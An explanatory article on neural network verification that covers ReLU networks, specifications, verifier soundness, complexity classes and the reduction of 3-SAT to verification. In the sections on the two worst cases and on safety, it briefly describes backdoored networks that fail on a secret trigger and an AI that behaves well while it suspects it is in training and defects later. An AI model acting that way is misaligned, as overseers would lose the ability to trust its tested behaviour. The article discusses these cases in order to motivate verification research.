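# Worst case over inputs versus worst case over models in neural network verification

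## Networks, specifications and verifiers

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that seeks to prove what a neural network can and cannot output. A proof covers every input in a stated region, including the infinitely many that would be missed by testing one input at a time. Engineers therefore want such proofs for networks in vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. The field has its own tools, a common file format and a yearly competition. For the most-studied type of network, the general verification problem is known to be intractable in the formal sense used in complexity theory.

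The property being verified covers every input to one network, while the intractability result concerns algorithms that must handle every network. We need to distinguish the two to judge how much the result matters for networks that people train in practice, and this requires exact definitions of the network, the property and the algorithm.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers, where the output of each layer is the input of the next. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum and applies a fixed activation function to the result. The units that compute the individual sums are called neurons. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes a layer's output as f(Ax + b), where x is the input, A is the weight matrix, b is the bias vector and f is the activation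 function. Verification treats the weights as fixed after training. A network is an architecture together with its weights, so changing one weight gives a different network.

A common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit: max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" where its sum is positive and "off" elsewhere. The output layer often has no ReLU and consists of plain weighted sums. Here is a complete ReLU network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two neurons, a and b, and one output, y:

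- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = a + b

At the input (0.9, 0.3), neuron a outputs 0.6 and neuron b outputs 0.2, so y = 0.8. At (0.2, 0.5), both sums are −0.3, so both neurons are off and y = 0.

Suppose somebody wants a guarantee that y never exceeds 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Testing individual points cannot provide it, because the square of allowed inputs contains infinitely many. The guarantee can be checked using activation patterns, which record which neurons are on at a given input. Within one pattern, each ReLU either always copies its sum or always outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one linear formula. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex region, for ReLU networks of any depth. In the example, neuron a switches along the line x₁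 = x₂ and neuron b along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. These lines are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles.

| Neurons on | Part of the square | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | right triangle | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| a only | bottom triangle | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| b only | top triangle | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| neither | left triangle | 0 | 0 |

A linear formula on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so three evaluations per triangle are enough. The output never exceeds 1, which is below the limit of 1.5, so the guarantee holds. If the limit had been 0.8, the same procedure would have found a violation, for instance (1, 0.5), where y = 1.

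With more inputs, the regions have far too many corners to visit. But each region is still the solution set of a list of linear inequalities, so finding the largest value of a linear formula over it is a linear programming problem, which fast algorithms can solve. Checking one pattern is therefore quick, but n neurons, each on or off, can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns. At a billion patterns a second, checking a network with 100 neurons could take about forty trillion years.

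That figure is an upper limit, which some networks stay well below. Hanin and Rolnick give the standard count of regions for a single layer of m neurons whose switching boundaries are in general position. With two inputs, this means that no two switching lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, and the count is 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2. Two neurons give all 4 possible regions, but ten give 56 out of a conceivable 1,024. Over the whole input space, the count falls below 2ᵐ only when there are fewer inputs than neurons in the layer, and an image classifier may have hundreds or thousands of inputs. In deeper networks, the weights can also rule out combinations. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives an example in which two neurons feed a third and seven of the eight patterns occur, because the third neuron subtracts 1 from the sum of the other two and so cannot be on while both are off.

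### Specifications

The requirement on the small network was a specification, which consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. In the notation of the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), the network f meets the specification if f(x) lies in the set Y whenever x lies in the set X. Both sets are usually defined by linear inequalities, which keeps the check for each activation pattern a linear program. A single counterexample, meaning an allowed input whose output falls outside Y, is enough to show that the network violates the specification.

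Useful specifications are hard to write down. Nobody can state in inequalities which arrays of pixels show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. But people can state that a small change to a picture should not change its label. This property is called local robustness. Given a reference input x₀ and a radius ε, it requires that every input within distance ε of x₀ receive the same class as x₀. Distance is often measured as the largest change to any single coordinate, so the allowed inputs form a box around x₀. According to *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), most existing verification work uses local robustness as its specification.

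The small network can serve as a classifier if inputs with y above 0.2 count as "high" and the rest as "low". The input x₀ = (0.2, 0.5) is low. If each coordinate can move by up to ε = 0.1, x₁ stays at or below 0.3 and x₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Both neurons remain off throughout this box, so it has a single activation pattern, y is always 0, and the network is robust there. With ε = 0.3, the box reaches (0.5, 0.2), where y = 0.3 and the label changes to high. Robustness at one point with one radius is a modest guarantee, because it doesn't cover inputs outside the box and it assumes that the label at x₀ is right.

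Some requirements cannot be stated with one input set and one output set. Global robustness compares the network's outputs on pairs of inputs from anywhere in a large region. A fairness requirement may compare two loan applicants who differ only in gender. Bollig expresses these in a richer logical language, which can also relate the output to the input, as in "the output is the larger of the two inputs". He illustrates this last requirement with two networks of identical shape. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes the maximum exactly. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and its function is much less obvious, but it does not compute the maximum, since it outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2.

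### Verifiers and what they return

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network and a specification and tries to decide whether every allowed input meets the condition. It can return "holds", "violated" (usually with a counterexample) or "unknown".

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" for a network that violates the specification. A program that always returned "unknown" would therefore be sound. A verifier is complete if it always returns either "holds" or "violated". Liu and colleagues add that a verdict of "violated" must also be correct, which excludes a program that rejects everything. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as accepting every true property, which allows a complete verifier to return "unknown" on false ones.

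Checking every activation pattern is sound and complete, but slow. A faster method, which is sound but incomplete, tracks only the range of each neuron. On the small network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a is at most 1. The same is true of b, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove a limit of 1.5, so the verifier has to return "unknown" even though the property holds. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons separately. Neuron a reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and neuron b only at (1, 1), so no input makes both equal 1. The strongest current tools combine the two methods. They compute fast bounds first and, where these are too loose, split the problem into cases (branch and bound).

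The yearly competition shows how practitioners weigh these errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an instance as a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, they put the burden of proof on the tool that returned "violated", because they can easily check that verdict by running the network on the supposed counterexample and looking at the output.

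Each file that the tools read describes a counterexample to the property. For the small network, the file would state that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the output exceeds 1.5. If no input fits the description, the property holds. The tools therefore report a successful proof as "unsatisfiable", which can confuse newcomers.

Most verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. A property proved for the exact network can therefore fail in the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic it outputs 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at about 15.000003. In the 2026 competition, a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recomputed its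 output in a fixed software environment. If that output met the description only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the result did not count against a rival that had returned "holds". *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out a new version of the file format that lets the user state which number type the verifier should assume. The complexity results for ReLU networks use exact arithmetic with fractions as weights, so rounding does not affect them.

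### P, NP, coNP and BPP

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time to solve them grows with the size of the instance. In verification, an instance is a network plus a specification, and its size is roughly the number of digits needed to write both down. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning its running time stays below some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Membership in P is the usual formal criterion for calling a problem "tractable". The number of activation patterns, 2ⁿ, grows faster than any such power.

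BPP is the version of P for algorithms that may flip coins. The algorithm must run in polynomial time and give the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every instance. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error as small as desired. The probability is over the coin flips alone, so an algorithm that works on most networks but fails on a few does not qualify. Many theorists believe that P and BPP are equal, but nobody has proved it.

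A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For 3, 5, 8 and 10, the split into 3 + 10 and 5 + 8 is a certificate, and checking it takes two additions. Finding a split in a long list of large numbers may take far longer. A problem is in coNP if every "no" instance has such a certificate. Deciding whether every split of a list leaves the sums unequal is in coNP, since a single equal split shows that the answer is "no". Every problem in P is in both classes. Most researchers expect that P is smaller than NP and that NP differs from coNP, but both questions are open.

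A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B also gives one for A, which translates the input and then solves B. So B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. An NP-complete problem can still have easy instances. For example, the splitting problem is NP-complete, but a simple method solves it quickly whenever the numbers in the list are small.

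Deciding whether some allowed input breaks the condition is a problem in NP. The natural certificate is the bad input itself, which can be checked quickly by running the network on it. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a gap in this argument as used in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues. Inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so the proof must also show that some bad input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange repair it by using an activation pattern, with one bit per neuron, as the certificate. Linear programming then determines whether the region with that pattern contains a bad input. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution that is short to write down, so a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample. The argument also shows that the problem is in P if the number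 of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network grows, because the number of patterns is then bounded. With no ReLU neurons, one linear program is enough.

Deciding whether no bad input exists is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP. A bad input is a short certificate that a network is unsafe, but there is no obvious short certificate that a network is safe. The direct proof of safety checks every activation pattern, as the table did for four, and may be exponentially long. Bollig gives matching results for specifications in his logical language, where finding a satisfying input is NP-complete and showing that none exists is coNP-complete. So unless NP equals coNP, no proof format gives every safe network a certificate that is both short and quick to check.

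Papers in the field often call verification NP-complete without distinguishing between asking whether some input violates the specification and asking whether every input satisfies it. The distinction doesn't affect running time, because an algorithm that always answers one question correctly also answers the other if "yes" and "no" are swapped. It does matter to someone who wants to check a verdict without repeating the work. They can confirm a verdict of "violated" by running the network once on the violating input.

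## The two worst cases told apart

Written out in full, the demand behind the intractability results contains two worst cases, one inside the other. With X and Y again standing for the allowed inputs and the acceptable outputs, and M for a class of networks, a verifier V is correct on M if

∀N ∈ M: [ V returns "holds" for N ⟺ ∀x ∈ X: N(x) ∈ Y ]

Here ∀ means "for every" and ⟺ means "exactly when". The inner "for every", over x, is the input quantifier. It is part of the property, so changing it changes which networks count as safe. The outer "for every", over N, is the model quantifier, which is part of the requirement on the algorithm V. Shrinking the class M reduces the number of networks on which V has to be right without changing what "safe" means.

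In the complexity results, M is the class of all ReLU networks, the specification can vary along with the network, and V must finish in polynomial time.

A claim about every x must hold for the worst x, so each quantifier can be read as a contest with an opponent who picks x. The opponent for the input quantifier acts after deployment, picking an input that makes the network misbehave. This could be an attacker or an ordinary user with an odd request. The opponent for the model quantifier acts before the verifier runs, picking weights that make the verifier slow or wrong. In a hardness proof, this opponent is the mathematician who constructs the network. Outside mathematics, it could be a supplier who has tampered with the weights. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes systems modified to behave differently on one "trigger"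 input, and warns that detecting the change before the trigger appears might be impossible.

A property can also allow the weights to vary, which is a different problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose weights are known only to within a tolerance. Without activation functions, ordinary verification needs only one linear program. Once the weights can vary too, the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so the equations are no longer linear. The paper proves that verification then becomes complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP. The model quantifier involves no such uncertainty. It covers many networks, each with exactly known weights, and the same algorithm must handle them one at a time.

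### Hardness belongs to a class of networks

For a single network and a single specification, either a program that only prints "holds" or one that only prints "violated" is correct, and it runs instantly. Perhaps nobody knows which one is correct, but computational complexity measures only a program's running time, not the work of finding the program. It therefore makes no sense to call one particular network NP-hard to verify.

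A lookup table extends the argument to any finite collection of networks. An architecture with w weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²ʷ possible settings. A table covering them all would be too large to build, but its mathematical existence is enough to rule out NP-hardness for the collection. A hardness proof therefore needs an infinite class of networks with no upper limit on their size.

This doesn't help an engineer who has one large network and doesn't know which of the two programs to trust. Manino and colleagues report that scaling verification beyond a few million neurons remains a challenge, and this difficulty is real whatever its formal status. But the trick shows that hardness depends on the choice of M, as the easy case with a bounded number of ReLU neurons suggested. The networks that ordinary training produces form another class, and a proof about all networks does not determine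 how hard it is to verify them.

### Why safety work keeps the input quantifier

One could also make the problem easier by weakening the inner quantifier, requiring only that the network behave well on nearly all inputs. This is enough for many purposes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where it is important to avoid the worst failures. Developers of a translation system can collect its mistakes and retrain, but a low average error rate gives little reassurance when one action can do irreversible damage, because developers then get no chance to learn from the mistake.

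The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, gives an example of such a requirement in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. An imagined AI engineering assistant reads a project description and suggests an action, and it should never suggest one that would cause large-scale harm. Suppose a second network, the catastrophe detector, reads the suggestion and outputs 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The two networks joined end to end form one larger network, and the requirement becomes a specification of the usual kind, that the output is 0 for every project description. The Center admits that it doesn't know how to build a good enough detector.

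Testing cannot establish such a requirement when failures are rare. Suppose a network fails on a random input with probability p. The chance that k independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ᵏ, or about e⁻ᵖᵏ for small p, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3/p tests. If the failure rate is one in a million, that is about three million tests, which is often feasible. If the rate is 2⁻⁶⁴, it is about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take roughly 1,750 years at a billion tests a second.

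A failure rate of 2⁻⁶⁴ on random inputs is easy to produce. A network has exactly this rate if it misbehaves only when 64 particular bits of its input match a stored password, and someone who knows the password can make it fail on the first attempt.

The example is worrying because of the password. A failure this rare would hardly matter if inputs in use came from the same distribution as the tests, since at ten billion queries a day it would turn up about once in five million years. More common failures can do harm even without an opponent. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even rare bad behaviour will occur. At ten billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a billion means about ten failures daily, yet a million tests before release would have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of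 revealing the problem. For far smaller rates, the case for covering every input depends on having a reason to expect bad inputs more often in use than in testing.

Inputs can drift away from the test distribution without anybody intending it, and Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this can make the worst behaviour much more likely. Users can also search for bad inputs on purpose, perhaps with more resources than the developer spent on testing. The Alignment Research Center adds that a capable AI system might behave well whenever it suspects that it is in training and act otherwise later. Such a system could wait for a signal that the testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day. UK AISI raises a related concern about guarantees from learning theory, which typically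 cover all but a small fraction ε of cases. The standard theory treats the failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, the model can choose where they fall.

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue instead that properties of neural networks should be probabilistic. If a network is fragile only at very unlikely inputs, it may be reasonable to call it robust. Training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on its entire input space, and a verifier that requires correct behavior on every input would keep returning "violated".

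The second argument is strong against ambitious specifications, such as labelling every possible picture correctly. It is weaker against a requirement that leaves a wide margin, such as never recommending one narrow kind of irreversible action, because a network can make many ordinary mistakes and still meet it. The first argument depends on unlikely inputs staying unlikely, which no longer holds once someone searches for them. Mangal and colleagues also concede that plain sampling may need too many samples to measure rare violations in practice, and they propose combining it with analysis of the network itself.

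In a middle position, an opponent picks a distribution of inputs instead of a single input. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a training scheme of this type, in which one process adjusts the distribution to make catastrophes as likely as possible while another adjusts the network to make them as unlikely as possible. The scheme needs a way to estimate the probability of catastrophe when it is far too small to measure by sampling. The organisation's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to build an estimator that stays reliable during this adversarial training, and to train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

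### Four combinations

Since the two quantifiers are independent, either can be relaxed while the other stays. Exact verification of arbitrary ReLU networks relaxes neither.

If inputs are drawn at random instead of chosen as the worst case, the failure rate of any network is easy to estimate. About 18,500 random tests are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number comes from a standard bound on sampling error and does not depend on the weights, so an opponent who picks the network can't increase the number of tests needed. The Alignment Research Center wants to match the performance of sampling for every setting of the weights by reasoning from the network's structure, an aim it calls the matching sampling principle.

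The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* keeps the worst case over inputs but relaxes it over models. It concerns Boolean circuits, which compute on bits, and the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier that accepts every circuit with this property when given a suitable hint, and that no hint can make it wrongly accept on 99% of random circuits. It may be wrong on the remaining 1%.

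The last combination replaces both worst cases with averages. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center considers how to estimate the mean output of a network with random weights on random inputs. The estimate has to be accurate only on average over the weights. The Center believes it has an algorithm that does as well as sampling, and supports this with experiments and a proof sketch.

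| | Worst case over models | Average case over models |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over inputs | Decide whether any given ReLU network meets its specification | Certify that a circuit has no forbidden input-output pair, with errors allowed on up to 1% of random circuits |
| Average case over inputs | Estimate any network's failure rate to within one percentage point | Estimate the mean output of networks with random weights |

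The rows differ partly in precision. If inputs are 64 bits long, a network with no bad input has a failure rate of 0, and a network with one bad input has a failure rate of 2⁻⁶⁴. An estimator precise enough to tell these apart would decide whether every input is safe, so estimating this precisely is at least as hard as verification. The Alignment Research Center accordingly notes that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard for general efficiently computable functions. The easy estimate in the table is fast because it ignores failures rarer than about one in a hundred, including those that matter most in high-stakes settings.

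### Three ways to relax the model quantifier

Now suppose every input must still be safe, but networks are drawn from a distribution D, for example by running a fixed training procedure from a random seed. The question belongs to average-case complexity, the study of how hard problems are on randomly drawn instances. "The verifier works on most networks" could then mean several things, each with different risks.

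In the most cautious version, the verifier may answer "unknown", but any verdict of "holds" or "violated" must be correct for every network. The probability of "unknown" for a network drawn from D must be at most some small δ. An opponent who supplies strange weights can then force an "unknown" but cannot obtain a false certificate of safety. Practical tools already have roughly this form when they work as intended, since they stop at a time limit instead of guessing. It is still an open question whether "unknown" can be made rare on large trained networks.

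A looser version lets the verifier return wrong verdicts on a fraction δ of networks. But if a training procedure yields 5 unsafe networks in every 1,000, a program that always returns "holds" is wrong on only 0.5% of networks, yet it is useless because it accepts every unsafe one. A useful bound has to limit the share of unsafe networks that the verifier accepts. The no-coincidence conjecture rules out the opposite trivial verifier, one that rejects everything, by requiring that the verifier be able to accept every circuit with the property.

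Even a bound on the share of unsafe networks accepted can mislead if developers keep retraining until a network passes, because repeated attempts select for the verifier's errors. Suppose a verifier accepts every safe network and only 1% of unsafe ones, but only 1 in 1,000 trained networks is safe. Out of 100,000 training runs, it accepts all 100 safe networks and about 999 unsafe ones. About ten in eleven of the networks that pass are unsafe, although the verifier's error rate has not changed.

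Another option is to give the verifier the training record as well as the weights. The record consists of the random seed, the data in the order used, and the intermediate weights. It could reveal what a part of the network does, or why certain weights have their values, when this is hard to discover from the final weights alone. The Alignment Research Center calls one version of its proposal "train and explain". In this version, a second algorithm follows training as it happens and writes an explanation of the network, in time at most proportional to the training time.

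A verifier with access to the record may be required never to be wrong or allowed rare errors. If any training procedure is allowed, it still faces the full worst case over models. The Alignment Research Center points out that a training algorithm with unlimited computing power can select the worst possible weights.

### The argument for relaxing it

The case for expecting tractable checks on trained networks, despite the hardness proofs, has four premises:

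1. Only networks that we train need checking.
2. The hardness proofs use networks that training does not produce.
3. Trained networks have structure that helps a verifier.
4. That structure can be found at acceptable cost.

The claim that only our own networks need checking depends on how the weights are chosen. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes a misaligned AI system, which may search for whatever gap its overseers have left, from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which is not working against them. Closing most of the gaps achieves little against such a system. But if dangerous models that could pass through training exist and are rare, it matters how rare they are. By the same reasoning, networks that defeat a verifier are harmless if training almost never reaches them.

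This reasoning fails when the weights come from someone else or have been altered after training. How much that matters depends on the relaxation. A verifier that is never wrong remains safe to use on networks supplied by an opponent, although it may fail to certify them. If a verifier is allowed rare errors, an opponent can search for the networks on which it errs. A verifier that relies on a training record also needs assurance that the record is genuine.

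The networks in the hardness proofs have weights chosen to encode another problem, so the proofs don't show how often gradient descent would produce such networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), which proves a hardness result for networks with small random changes to their weights, notes that its theorem starts from worst-case networks and does not predict how long verifiers take on trained ones. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms that exploit special architectures or safety margins created by training. Showing that the known proofs don't cover trained networks would remove one reason to expect verifying them to be hard, but it would not show that verifying them is easy. Someone might still find a proof that covers them, and verification could be slow in practice even without one.

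The positive part of the argument is that structure can help, which *Competing with sampling* illustrates with a catastrophe that requires three conditions at once. Each condition holds with probability one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect an event this rare, but estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately takes about three million. The example assumes a very convenient structure, and it gives a small probability, not a proof that no bad input exists. Whether real trained networks contain comparable structure is an empirical question.

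Learning theory has a similar puzzle. Neural networks can represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time, yet they learn practical tasks well, so something about practical tasks must make them easier. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad local minima are not what separates typical problems from the worst ones in tree tensor networks, the simplified models it studies. Bad local minima are settings of the weights that are far from the best but that no small change improves, so gradient descent can get trapped in them. Even where practice is clearly easier than the worst case, then, the reason can be hard to identify, and in verification it is less clear that practice is easier at all.

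Even if helpful structure exists, finding it might take as much computation as checking every activation pattern. The Alignment Research Center is optimistic because training had to select the weights in a feasible amount of time. It compares this with a logical formula made of many clauses, where a random assignment of true and false satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. For 100 randomly chosen clauses, treating them as independent gives a probability of about 1.6 in a million that a random assignment satisfies them all. That estimate is sensible for a random formula but could be far off if somebody selected the formula to be easy to satisfy, and someone who had watched the selection would know not to use it.

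The hope is that an algorithm that tracks training could collect this sort of knowledge as it goes, using about as much compute as training does. The selection process exists and is fast, but that doesn't guarantee that such an algorithm exists, because a process can produce an object quickly without producing a usable account of its properties. If the algorithm does exist, the Alignment Research Center would accept an explanation that takes as long to find as the weights, which would double the compute needed to produce a model.

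## How a logical formula is turned into a ReLU network

The basic proof that verification is NP-hard translates each logical formula into a ReLU network and a specification. Some input to the network violates the specification exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes the formula true. An algorithm that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore also quickly decide whether a formula can be made true, a problem for which nobody has found a fast method. Sälzer and Lange's version of the proof repairs one from 2017, needs only four kinds of component, and is short enough to work through in full.

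### 3-SAT

The logical problem is 3-SAT, where SAT is short for satisfiability. A 3-SAT formula contains variables X₁, X₂ and so on, each of which can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as X₁ or ¬X₁ (read "not X₁"). Three literals joined by "or" (∨) form a clause, which is true if at least one of them is true. The formula joins its clauses by "and" (∧), so it is true only if every clause is. Here is a formula with three variables and two clauses, cut down from a longer example by Sälzer and Lange:

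(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃)

The first clause fails only when all three variables are false. The second fails only when X₁ and X₃ are true and X₂ is false. The other six assignments satisfy the formula.

3-SAT asks whether a given formula has any satisfying assignment, and some formulas have none. For example, with three variables, there are eight ways to choose which of them a clause negates, and each of the eight resulting clauses rules out a different assignment. A formula containing all eight clauses therefore has no satisfying assignment.

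A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some formulas. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, every problem in NP can be translated into it. A reduction from 3-SAT to verification then translates all of these problems into verification, which shows that verification is NP-hard.

### Gadgets

The network has one input per variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons, known as gadgets, carry out the logical operations:

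- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- and(v₁, …, vₘ) = v₁ + … + vₘ
- bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

The "not" gadget swaps 0 and 1 and needs no ReLU. The "or" gadget takes the values of the three literals in a clause. If all three are 0, its ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. A plain sum a + b + c would not work, because a clause with two true literals would count as 2 and could make up for a false clause elsewhere.

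The "and" gadget adds the values of the m clauses. The total is m exactly when every clause has the value 1. The specification checks whether the total is m, so "and" needs no ReLU either.

These three gadgets would be enough if every input were 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. Suppose every input is ½. Each literal then has the value ½, negated or not, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1½ and every "or" gadget outputs 1. The total is m for every formula, including the unsatisfiable one with eight clauses.

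The specification cannot exclude ½ by restricting the inputs directly, because a list of linear inequalities that allows two points also allows every point on the line between them. Any list that allows 0 and 1 therefore allows ½. The "bool" gadget makes it possible to restrict an output instead. Its first two terms add up to the distance between x and ½, and its result is 0 exactly when that distance is ½, which means that x is 0 or 1. The result is negative between 0 and 1 and positive outside that range. The network outputs this result for each input, and the specification can require it to be 0.

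### The example as a network

Sälzer and Lange give each negation a separate neuron with no activation function. Folding the negations into the weights produces the same function with fewer neurons. In the second clause of the example, ¬X₁ becomes 1 − x₁ and ¬X₃ becomes 1 − x₃, so the sum inside the "or" gadget is

1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.

The whole network has a single layer of eight ReLU neurons. Neurons c₁ and c₂ belong to the two clauses, and each input xᵢ has two neurons, pᵢ and qᵢ, for its "bool" gadget.

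| ReLU neuron | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| c₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| p₁ | −1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| q₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| p₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| q₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| p₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 | ½ |
| q₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −½ |

The output layer has no ReLU. It consists of four weighted sums:

- y = 2 − c₁ − c₂
- z₁ = p₁ + q₁ − ½
- z₂ = p₂ + q₂ − ½
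- z₃ = p₃ + q₃ − ½

The specification allows every real input and forbids one output, namely y = 2 with z₁, z₂ and z₃ all equal to 0. A bad input is one that produces this output. Three inputs show how the parts work together:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | c₁ | c₂ | y | z₁, z₂, z₃ | Bad input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | yes |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | no |
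| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −½, −½, −½ | no |

The first input makes X₁ and X₂ true, which satisfies both clauses. The second makes X₁ and X₃ true, so all three literals of the second clause are false, c₂ is 1 and y is less than 2. The third gives y = 2 but does not represent a truth assignment, and the "bool" gadgets exclude it.

This network has exactly six bad inputs, one for each satisfying assignment. They are isolated points, so a random point in the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being one of them. Random testing would therefore almost certainly never find a violation.

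### The proof in both directions

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the same construction gives a network with 2n + m ReLU neurons and n + 1 outputs. The forbidden output is y = m with every zᵢ equal to 0. The proof has to show that some input produces this output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Suppose first that some assignment satisfies the formula. Set xᵢ to 1 if the assignment makes Xᵢ true and to 0 otherwise. Every input is 0 or 1, so every zᵢ is 0. Each literal is 1 if true and 0 if false. Every clause contains a true literal, so its three literals add up to at least 1. Its ReLU therefore outputs 0, and its "or" gadget outputs 1. With m clauses, y = m, so the input is bad.

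Now suppose that some input is bad. Every zᵢ is 0, so every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and the input represents an assignment. Each "or" gadget outputs 1 minus the output of a ReLU, and a ReLU's output is never negative, so the gadget outputs at most 1. The outputs of the m gadgets add up to m, so each gadget must output exactly 1. The ReLU for each clause must then output 0, which means that the clause's literals add up to at least 1. At least one literal in each clause is therefore true, so the assignment satisfies every clause.

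The translation must also be fast. Each clause adds one neuron and each variable adds two. Apart from the output bias m, all weights and biases are small numbers such as −1 or ½. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses becomes a network with 6,000 ReLU neurons, which a program can write down quickly. A polynomial-time verifier that was correct for every ReLU network would therefore make 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, solvable in polynomial time.

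Some hidden neurons in Sälzer and Lange's layout have no activation function, which is unusual in practice. Sälzer and Lange show that these neurons are not essential. Any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so two ReLU neurons with opposite weights can replace each of them.

### Short certificates for bad inputs

NP-completeness also requires the problem to be in NP. Sälzer and Lange's proof of this uses an activation pattern as the certificate and linear programming to check it. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, the conference version of their paper, first give every neuron's output its own variable. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the weighted sum s and the output v. The equation v = max(0, s) is not linear, but it becomes linear once someone has guessed whether the neuron is on:

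- If the guess is "on", replace the equation with s ≥ 0 and v = s.
- If the guess is "off", replace it with s ≤ 0 and v = 0.

Guessing whether each ReLU neuron is active or inactive turns the network into linear equations and inequalities. The input conditions and the description of the forbidden output are already linear, so all these constraints together form one linear program about as large as the network.

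If this program has a solution, its input values form a bad input, because running the network on them reproduces all the other values. Conversely, if a bad input exists, running the network on it gives a pattern of on and off neurons, and the values from that run solve the linear program for that pattern. So a bad input exists exactly when at least one pattern gives a solvable program.

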